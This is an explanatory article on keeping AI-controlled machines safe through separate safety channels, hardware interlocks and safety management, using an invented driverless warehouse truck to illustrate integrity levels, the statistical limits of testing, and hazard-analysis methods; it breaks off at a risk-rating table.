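# Keeping AI-controlled machines safe when the software cannot be trusted alone: separated safety functions, hardware interlocks and safety management systems

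## The parts of a safe machine and the terms used for them

An AI-controlled machine is a vehicle, robot or industrial plant in which learned software, or other software that nobody has fully verified, decides what the machine does in normal operation. Even when such software works well, its builders may not have good grounds for saying that it will never injure anyone. The usual solution comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from being hurt, such as a brake that closes when a sensor detects an obstacle or a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers let the learned software control the ordinary work and rely on other, simpler parts that they can check to prevent serious injury. Those parts wear out, people bypass them and the site around them changes, so the organisation that runs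 the machine also has a role in keeping it safe.

### A warehouse truck

Our example is an invented driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people walk. Its figures are assumptions wherever they appear. The truck weighs two tonnes with its load, travels at up to 2 metres per second and runs 4,000 hours a year. The warehouse has fifty of these trucks. Four things can keep such a truck from injuring someone.

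The AI controller, in this case a learned planner, uses camera images and a map to choose the path and speed. In normal operation it prevents nearly all collisions by steering around people.

A safety channel works beside it, with its own sensor, logic and way of stopping the truck. A laser scanner at the front measures the distance to objects ahead. If something enters a fixed zone, a small safety controller cuts the power to the drive motor, and springs apply the brakes. No command from the planner can prevent this.

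Physical protection needs no decision. A steel barrier keeps the truck out of the packing area, and the motor's gearing prevents the truck from going faster than 2 metres per second.

Another part is the organisation, which decides where the trucks may run, tests the brakes, trains the staff and approves each new version of the planner.

In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues from German occupational safety bodies compare two versions of a driverless transport vehicle, much like the truck, that learns to improve its own navigation. In the first version, conventionally programmed sensors and speed control prevent collisions, and they find that it can meet the European Union's Machinery Directive. In the second, a learning program also adjusts the speed. They conclude that this version cannot meet the directive at present, because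 no proven method exists for assessing the risk. The two vehicles might behave identically for years, but only in the second can a wrong decision by the learning program, which nobody can assess, lead to an injury.

### Hazard, risk and safe state

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems. Its definitions also appear in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469) on how functional safety applies to AI. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The next is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, and the draft of the new edition's definitions part adds terms for AI software.

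Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A moving two-tonne truck, for example, is a hazard even when the aisle is empty. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the truck driving on while somebody stands in its path. Some writers on software use "hazard" for that dangerous situation instead, so it is useful to check which sense is meant.

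Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. The standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art. A truck is therefore safe if its remaining risk is tolerable for a stated use, even though it could still hurt someone.

A safety function brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one particular hazardous event. "Stop the truck when a person enters the zone ahead" is one safety function, and "hold the raised forks when a hydraulic hose bursts" is another. Each needs its own design and proof. "Keep people safe" is not a safety function because it doesn't specify a hazardous event.

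A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the hazard cannot cause harm. This working definition is more useful than the official one in the process industry's standard, which a glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric quotes as the state of the process when safety is achieved. That wording is close to circular. For a truck on a level floor, the safe state is standing still without drive power. If the truck is holding a pallet four metres up on its forks, cutting the power is not enough, because gravity can still bring the pallet down. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, point out that vertical axes therefore need an additional measure, such as a supplementary mechanical brake or a valve that traps the fluid in the cylinder. For some other machines,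 such as an aircraft in flight, no switch can produce a safe state.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems and other protective measures working correctly. The truck's scanner and brakes contribute to functional safety because they protect people only if they work when needed. Rounding off a sharp corner makes the truck safer but doesn't change its functional safety.

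All these terms apply to the whole machine in its surroundings. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates this with safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve on a tank with thinner walls may protect people better. Similarly, improving the accuracy of the truck's planner makes collisions rarer but no less severe.

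### Random and systematic failures

Parts of a safety channel can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance in a physical component, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a spring breaks. Engineers can't predict when a given relay will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate from experience with thousands of the same type. Adding a second relay in series gives protection because the two seldom fail together.

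A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or procedures, and only changing that cause eliminates it. Suppose an engineer sets the scanner's zone for dry concrete, but the floor by the loading doors is wet every winter. All fifty trucks will then stop too late there. Replacing a scanner would not help, and a second scanner with the same setting would fail too. Hauke and colleagues describe a similar problem with two ordinary industrial controllers in parallel, where one power surge can make both fail.

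Software has only systematic failures, because it does not wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes. A flipped bit in a memory chip is a hardware failure, even if it disrupts the program. An ISO definition reproduced in *Random Failure*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC, describes bugs as faults already present in the program that cause a failure when input data activate them. These failures can look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A program's failure rate therefore depends on how it is used, and a rate measured in one warehouse may be a poor guide to how often the program will fail in another.

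Mattiuzzo and colleagues dispute that this rule holds for machine learning. They argue that a program that keeps learning in service changes after its builders have assessed it, and that it may fail because it learned a bad strategy, without any programming error. Both points are fair, but they do not make the failures random. A planner that stopped learning before delivery repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions recur, and the cause lies in its data or design, which fits the definition of a systematic failure quite well. Engineers prevent systematic failures by writing down what a program must do and checking the program against it. This works less well for learned functions because, as ISO/IEC observe, their behaviour depends more on data than on a specification, and testing alone cannot make up for this.

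### Safety integrity levels and performance levels

Standards grade safety functions by how rarely they must fail. IEC 61508 has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Machine builders often use ISO 13849-1 instead, which has five performance levels (PL a to PL e). Each occasion when a safety function has to act is called a demand, and the measure of failure depends on how often demands occur. If they occur at most once a year, engineers use the probability that the function fails on demand (PFD). For more frequent or continuous demands, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

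| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) | Matching PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b (from 3 × 10⁻⁶ up) and c (below that) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

Hauke and colleagues note that SIL 4 does not occur in machinery. Its lower limit is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which the British safety regulator HSE gives as the lowest rate anyone may claim for a system in high or continuous demand.

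People step in front of the trucks every day, so the stopping function operates in high-demand mode. Suppose it needs SIL 2, which means between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation and one in 1 million. That rate is low for one truck, but the fleet runs 200,000 hours a year, so some truck would lose its stopping function about once every five years at the weak end of SIL 2 and about once every fifty at the strong end. For an injury to happen, someone must also be in the truck's path and the planner must fail to avoid them.

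The calculation is simpler for low demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required PFD as h/d, where h is the tolerable rate of the hazardous event and d is the rate of demands. Suppose the planner steers the truck toward the open edge of the loading dock once in five years (d = 0.2 per year), and the company accepts one fall in a thousand years (h = 0.001 per year). The function that stops the truck at the edge then needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2.

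Now suppose that a new version of the planner heads for the edge once a year. Although the safety channel is unchanged, the expected interval between falls shrinks from a thousand years to two hundred. HSE warns that when ordinary control systems fail more often, they make more demands on the safety system. Mattiuzzo and colleagues make the same point about a pallet-loading robot that learns its own loading strategy, where the risk assessment has to include a demand rate that the strategy cannot exceed. The quality of the AI controller therefore still matters when it is separated from the safety function, because the safety calculation depends on an assumption about how often the controller errs, and somebody has to keep checking that assumption.

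The numbers in the table mainly cover random hardware failures. Each level also sets rules for specification, design, review and testing to guard against systematic failures, and these rules get stricter as the level rises. Hauke and colleagues write that excellent failure figures are worth nothing if the designers have overlooked something fundamental or if someone uses the product in the wrong environment. To show that a device meets a SIL, a supplier therefore needs a record of how the team developed it as well as a calculated PFH.

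Under these rules, a safety channel may contain software, and many do. ISO 13849-1 has requirements for safety software at every performance level (PL). Hauke and colleagues describe a deliberately laborious process for meeting them. The team writes a specification from the safety function, and someone other than its author reviews it. Programmers work within a restricted part of the language, test new modules one by one, test the complete program on its hardware, and finally check the result against the specification. For PL d and e, they also trace how data and control pass through the code.

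Such software is usually small, which makes it easier to check. The handbook cites published estimates of about 25 errors per thousand lines in normal software and two or three in well-written software. Even at the lower rate, a safety program with an assumed length of 2,000 lines would start with four to six errors, but reviewers can read every line. The decisive test, however, is whether developers can state what the software has to do. Mattiuzzo and colleagues give the example of a guarding system that merges the images from three optical sensors into a three-dimensional picture of a danger zone and stops the machine when anything enters. This software is complex, but its task can be stated, so developers can still build and assess it by proven methods.

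### The order of risk reduction

A safety function comes after safe design. IEC 61508 and the Machinery Directive follow the same three steps: make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices for the risks that remain, then inform users about any risks still left.

For the truck, safe design might mean a route that never crosses a footpath, or a lower top speed. Reducing the loaded truck's speed from 2 metres per second to 1 cuts its kinetic energy from 4,000 joules to 1,000. The motor or gearing has to set the limit, because a speed that the planner only tends to choose is not a protective measure. The second step covers barriers, the scanner, the brakes and all of functional safety. The third covers floor markings, warning signs and training.

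The measures come in this order because a hazard that no longer exists needs no maintenance, while a protective device can fail and a warning works only if someone, who may be tired, notices it and acts. Hauke and colleagues accept relying on information, such as warnings, to reduce risk only in exceptional cases, where technical protection would not be economically reasonable. After each measure, the designers must also check whether it has created a new hazard. For instance, the barrier around the packing area may leave a gap where a truck could crush someone against the steel.

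### The organisation as part of the protection

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, duties and routines by which an organisation finds its safety risks, controls them and checks that the controls still work. The idea comes from aviation and the process industry (oil, gas and chemicals). The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United nations agency for air transport, requires airlines to run an SMS, and European law requires the same of the operators of major chemical sites. Both industries depend on protective equipment that may sit idle for years. HSE guidance on such equipment explains that a dangerous failure missed by the built-in diagnostics stays hidden, and that the probability that one has occurred grows until somebody finds and repairs it. The PFD calculation therefore has to assume how often people test the equipment. Systematic failures depend on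 the organisation even more directly. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from the consultancy Kenexis leaves random failures to the PFD calculation and systematic ones to the management system. In the warehouse, the SMS covers matters such as who tests the brakes and how often, and who may change the scanner's zone when the floor by the loading doors gets wet.

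## Why testing and verification of the AI software are not enough

The scanner, the safety controller and the spring brakes cost money, and every needless stop delays a pallet. Suppose the company that runs the fifty trucks proposes to remove these safeguards because the planner has steered the fleet for a year without hitting anyone. Whether that is reasonable depends on how low a failure rate one such year can establish.

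### What failure-free hours can establish

If the planner makes dangerous errors, such as driving at a person, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). At a rate of 3/T, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower. If the planner completes T hours without a dangerous error, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 3/T. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/T. If one dangerous error occurs during the T hours, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/T.

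The fleet's clean year covers 200,000 hours, which supports a dangerous failure rate of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is too high even for SIL 1. The stopping function that the planner would replace needs SIL 2, which at its strictest allows one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Establishing that rate takes 30 million clean hours, which is about 3,400 years for one machine running day and night, or 3.4 years for a thousand machines.

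| Highest rate claimed, per hour | Clean hours needed (95% confidence) | One machine, day and night | The fifty trucks (assumed 200,000 hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 8 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1.5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 150 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 15,000 years |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the later hours resemble the tested ones and that somebody notices every dangerous error. In the warehouse, the scanner stops the truck before most planner errors can hurt anyone, so a year without injuries reflects the performance of the planner and the scanner together. To judge the planner alone, the company would have to count every time the scanner stopped a truck that was heading for a person. Similarly, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine reused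 code that had seemed safe on an earlier model, where hardware interlocks hid its faults.

The record also applies to only one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it did not. Retraining is a more drastic change than most repairs because it can alter every weight in the network. If the company retrains the planner each month, each version collects about 17,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The earlier hours may still count for something if the new version behaves much like the old one. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and a new planner that behaves like the old one in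 most aisles may still behave differently in a safety-critical situation.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the same argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a typical aircraft requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With ten thousand copies, the wait would still be 114 years. The requirement is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of a thousand aircraft over thirty years.

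Repairing faults as testing finds them makes a program more reliable, but reaching the target this way could take far too long. Statistical models can use the history of repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied such models to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

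Faults that often cause errors get removed early. Each of the remaining faults rarely causes an error, but there may be many of them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Simulation has made testing much cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this shifts the limits, but add that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges the test results are correct. For the warehouse, someone would have to show that simulated workers step out from behind racks as real ones do, and that the planner responds to simulated camera images as it would to real ones. A developer can also save time by testing only the difficult moments, since most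 hours in an aisle are uneventful, but that requires knowing which moments are difficult and how often they occur.

The standard reference for road vehicles is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death, which is the 3/T rule with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

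Kalra and Paddock derived the 275 million miles from the binomial distribution. For the 8.8 billion miles they used the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which was accurate enough because they expected 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this sort for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, but neither figure has this problem. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2025) makes the fairer criticism that the report mentions neither of the 1993 papers, which had made the case for aircraft more than two decades earlier.

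*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard says it is very difficult to demonstrate very high reliability with such tests.

### Several versions of the same program

Engineers deal with unreliable hardware by duplicating it, and N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run at once, and the majority decides the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testing could establish the failure rate of each version, and the rate of joint failure could then be calculated from it.

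Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a 28th program they had checked with particular care.

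Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

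They also traced the mistakes to their causes. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the preliminary analysis found that the shared faults involved versions from both universities. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who have never met make mistakes in the same parts.

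Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was modest, since they had studied one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not say that several versions are useless. According to Littlewood and Strigini, later experiments found that extra versions do improve reliability, but much less than they would if the versions failed independently. Only very long testing could establish how much they improve it in a given case.

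*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to produce many versions of a program with language models, now that each version costs so little. The lower cost doesn't make the versions' errors independent. If students in Virginia and California shared misconceptions, versions from a single language model may well share more. A second planner for the truck, trained on the same images by a different team, might also share the first planner's errors.

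### What machine learning adds

Everything so far applies to software that people write from a specification, but learned components depend mainly on data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and sensor reading, so a specification by data is always incomplete. For cases that fall between the examples, safety rests on the hope that the network will respond in an intermediate way. Engineers cannot write down which patterns of pixels show a person, so they cannot check a network that detects people line by line, as they could check the code for a rule such as "stop if anything is closer than 1.5 metres".

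The missing specification also undermines the statistics. The 3/T rule assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, and this assumption can fail in several ways with learned components. The training images may leave out part of the operating domain, the places and conditions in which the machine is allowed to run automatically. A network trained in a simulator may perform poorly on images from real cameras. Learning also tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. If few of the truck's training images show people crouching, the planner might do well all year and then, with no change to its software, do badly during the annual stocktaking, when half the staff are crouching to count boxes.

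Learned systems can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies mention a program that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on the snow in the background. It would have passed any test whose pictures came from the same collection.

Adding a second program that recognises unfamiliar situations and stops the truck helps, but if that program was also trained, it has the same weakness. Networks learn little besides the features they need for their training task, so they may fail to detect that an object is new if it differs in some other respect. The National Academies conclude that neither recognition nor novelty detection will ever be perfect, and that designers have to plan for both to fail.

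Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, avoids the problem of endless testing if it works. For neural networks, some methods can prove, for example, that altering an image by less than a certain amount will not change the network's answer. The National Academies report that these methods cover only highly restrictive classes of change and do not scale to large, deep networks. A guarantee about tiny changes to one picture of a standing worker also does not extend to a picture of a crouching one. "The truck never drives at a person" would be a useful theorem, but stating it requires a formal definition of what a person looks like to a camera. In practice, verification of these networks still relies on testing, which has the limits already described.

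Finally, the planner runs on a physical processor, which can fail at random. A damaged memory cell may change a stored weight or an intermediate result, and the network will still produce a plausible-looking path. Testing beforehand cannot rule this out, because the fault arises later. Running the planner on two processors and comparing their outputs would catch many such faults, but it would not catch mistakes the planner has learned, because both processors would repeat them.

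### The advice in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508, a standard dating from 2010, grades programming techniques, including AI, by their suitability at each SIL. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, report that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and verify against its specification. They read this as practically forbidding AI in much critical infrastructure.

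The entry is narrower than that. *AI at work*, a review of technical standards by Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), describes it as concerning AI used to correct errors, with a neutral rating at SIL 1. It also notes that another part of the standard describes AI favourably, as an efficient way to predict and correct faults, and that the standard does not cover the specifics of AI systems at all. The 2010 edition was evidently written with little idea of a neural network that steers a truck. Still, the reasons listed by Sovrano and Masetti apply to learned steering at least as strongly as to learned error correction, so it would be odd to treat the omission as permission. The advice concerns the software that carries out safety functions, so it does not bar an AI planner from a machine whose safety functions are separate from the planner.

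Sovrano and Masetti expected an adapted or replacement standard by 2024, but none came. The draft of the next edition contains AI terms, but these do not permit anything by themselves, and the 2010 advice stands until that edition replaces it. ISO/IEC's technical report is not a substitute for the missing standard, because documents of that type provide information and do not set requirements.

### Software that has earned trust

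Some software deserves a great deal of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the American telephone network, whose computerised switches were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence of their reliability came from very many copies running for years, which provided more hours of operation than any test laboratory could. But this kind of evidence is available only after people have started to rely on the product.

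Methods for proving software correct have also advanced. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but knew of no case where they did. In 2009 Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, behave as specified. Some doubt remains because the proof assumes that the processor works and that the specification is correct, but it gives much stronger assurance than a year without accidents.

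Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini would agree with much of this. In their 2011 article, they complain that readers credit them with a fixed numerical limit that they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect.

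A more serious objection is that the 3/T rule uses only the test results. Engineers usually know something about a program beforehand, such as who wrote it, by what method, and how well similar products have worked. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior knowledge with test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach. They found that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen T hours without failure should give even odds that the next T hours will also be free of failure. Prior knowledge can justify better odds, but only as far as it is well founded. To conclude after a thousand hours of failure-free testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed that figure before the test.

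A good development method does not justify such a belief on its own either. If a method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. The chance of failure is then one in twelve, far higher than one in 10 million.

Prior evidence can do much better when it supports the claim that a program has no dangerous fault at all, which may be true of a small program. Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their 2011 article that careful development and proof are evidence for this claim, not for any particular failure rate. If a reviewer is justifiably 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, the chance that it will ever fail dangerously through its own design is at most 1%, however many hours it runs. This argument can be made for a 2,000-line safety program with a clear specification, but not for a planner known to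 misread some fraction of its camera images.

### What driverless mileage shows

The strongest evidence for learned control comes from driverless taxis. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the taxi company Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to the end of January that year. They compared the crashes Waymo must report to American regulators with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were reduced by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The cars did not do significantly worse in any of eleven types of crash.

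This is good evidence that, in those areas and over that period, Waymo's service injured fewer people than human drivers would have. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, which is a reason for others to repeat it, but the crash reports are public. The study covers the whole vehicle as Waymo operates it, including its sensors and backup systems, so the result cannot be attributed to the learned software alone.

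Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 0.6 deaths on average, so a fleet with the same death rate would probably have none. The mileage is also only about a fifth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock called for. Waymo has driven a good deal farther since, and a large fleet can eventually cover the distance that they thought impractical before launch, but testing after launch makes the public part of the test.

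Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher who took part in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, warns against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk conditions. Kusano and colleagues matched their benchmarks to reduce that problem. Koopman also points out that a good average can hide hot spots, where the risk falls on particular people or comes from driving we would call negligent in a human. For example, a fleet could halve injuries overall and still be unacceptably dangerous to wheelchair users.

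Driving more safely than humans is also different from meeting a SIL. At an assumed 25 miles per hour, 56.7 million miles take about 2.3 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would support a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 1. This figure would describe a mixture of software versions in particular American cities, so it could not be applied to a new version, let alone to a warehouse.

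### What the argument rules out

The truck's scanner is therefore worth keeping because one channel of software is not enough when nobody can state its task completely and the required failure rate is far lower than testing can demonstrate. This argument does not apply to all software, and it does not automatically favour hardware. Littlewood and Strigini warn that "build it in hardware instead" is usually no solution, because a circuit that performs an equally complicated function can contain equally subtle design faults. They grant that hardware may discourage designers from adding complexity, which is much of its value here.

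Testing works well for a function that acts rarely and that engineers can try out quickly. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that receives one input a day. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the system needs little more than a year of testing even for the aircraft requirement. The truck's stop at the edge of the loading dock is a function of this kind. The company accepts one fall in a thousand years. To show that the planner alone achieves this, it would need 3,000 years of operation without a fall. Suppose the company adds a separate edge sensor that cuts the drive power. If the planner runs for three years without heading for the edge, the company can claim that it does so at most once a year. The stop may then fail in one approach out of a thousand, and 3,000 successful trials under realistic conditions would show that it meets this limit. The company can carry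 out both tests, but it can combine their results in this way only if the planner and the stop do not fail for the same reason.

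## Stating the core safety requirements

The company can test the stop at the loading dock 3,000 times because everyone agrees that the truck passes if it stops before the edge. For most hazards, engineers first have to work out what the test should be. They do this in a fixed order, setting the limits within which the machine will run, listing its hazards, rating the risk of each, and writing a requirement for every risk that is too high. Each requirement specifies a safe state and the time allowed to reach it.

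### Limits and misuse

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, designers begin by defining the machine's limits of space, time and use. Hauke and colleagues do this for a paper-cutting guillotine. The space limits include room for the operator to handle the paper. The time limit is a service life of about 20 years. Over that time, worn parts may take longer to stop the blade, so the machine has to detect a slow stop and shut down. The use limits cover the permitted materials, the operating modes and the people nearby.

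We will assume the truck's operating domain is level concrete floors, dry or wet, in aisles at least 3 metres wide, with trained adult staff. Someone must be able to enforce each of these conditions. The National Academies warn that a machine that relies on machine learning to tell whether it is inside its operating domain will sometimes get this wrong too. If the company excluded wet floors, the truck would need a reliable way to recognise them. It is simpler to include wet floors and allow for the longer stopping distance.

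Designers must also consider foreseeable misuse, including defeating the safeguards. Staff may ride on the forks, or tape over a scanner that stops the truck for every loose strip of plastic wrap. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers, the newest edition of that standard requires designers to minimise any motive for defeating a safety function. A protective zone much larger than necessary can therefore make the truck more dangerous, because needless stops give staff a reason to disable the scanner.

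### Finding the hazards

Next, designers list the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, assuming it has no protective measures yet. People get close to the truck when they clean it, free a jammed pallet or repair the forks, although these tasks get less attention than automatic driving. The textbook chapter *Safety* explains that analysts can work forward from a possible mistake to its consequences, or backward from an accident to its possible causes. No technique is guaranteed to find every hazard, which is a good reason to use more than one.

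Three techniques from the car industry suit AI-controlled machines, and VDA (2025), the German carmakers' association, lists them as separate methods. The oldest is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. The team considers how each function of the vehicle could malfunction and what would happen in different situations. For example, the truck harms no one if it brakes for no reason in an empty aisle, but if it does so on a bend with a raised pallet, the load may fall on someone. The team rates how severe the injury would be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. From these ratings it derives a safety goal and a required level of integrity, which neither of the other two methods provides.

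A HARA starts from malfunctions, but the planner may overlook a crouching worker even when every part of the truck is working. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) distinguishes hazards caused by failures from hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance. The standard covers the second kind, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Analysts look for functional insufficiencies, such as a camera's poor contrast in dim light, and for the triggering conditions that make them dangerous, such as a worker in dark overalls crouching at dusk. They can then improve the camera, test the planner under those conditions or exclude them from the operating domain. A single missed image hardly matters if the planner detects the worker in the next one, but twenty misses in a row may cause a collision, and ISO 21448 gives little help in describing such runs of errors.

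System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can arise from the way parts and people interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown. The leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed.

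An STPA has four steps. The team names the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for unsafe commands, and works out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which we can apply to the truck's brakes:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed, so the truck drives on toward a person.
- The command itself does harm, as when the truck brakes hard on a bend with a raised load.
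- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command ends too soon or lasts too long, so the brakes release while a technician is still pulling plastic wrap out of a wheel.

The last of these could happen if a remote supervisor sees an empty aisle on the screen and restarts the truck. A HARA of the truck's functions could easily miss this because nothing malfunctions, and an analysis of the planner's performance would miss it too. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) has templates for turning each unsafe command into a requirement, such as "Controller X shall provide CMD Y within F seconds of G".

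Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are leading proponents of the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* cites an STPA of one vehicle system that produced over 1,000 causal factors, all of which need review. In *STPA Step 4*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to carry out the last step, partly because beginners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

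The methods work well together. ISO 21448 suggests using STPA to find triggering conditions, although Ahlbrecht points out in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* that STPA was not designed for this and needs adapting. A sensible plan for the truck would be to extend the hazard list using STPA and ISO 21448, and then rate every hazard on it.

### Rating the risk

Machine builders usually rate risks with the risk graph in ISO 13849-1. The designer makes three choices, which together determine the required performance level.

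| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | PL a | PL b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | PL b | PL c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | PL c | PL d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | PL d | PL e |

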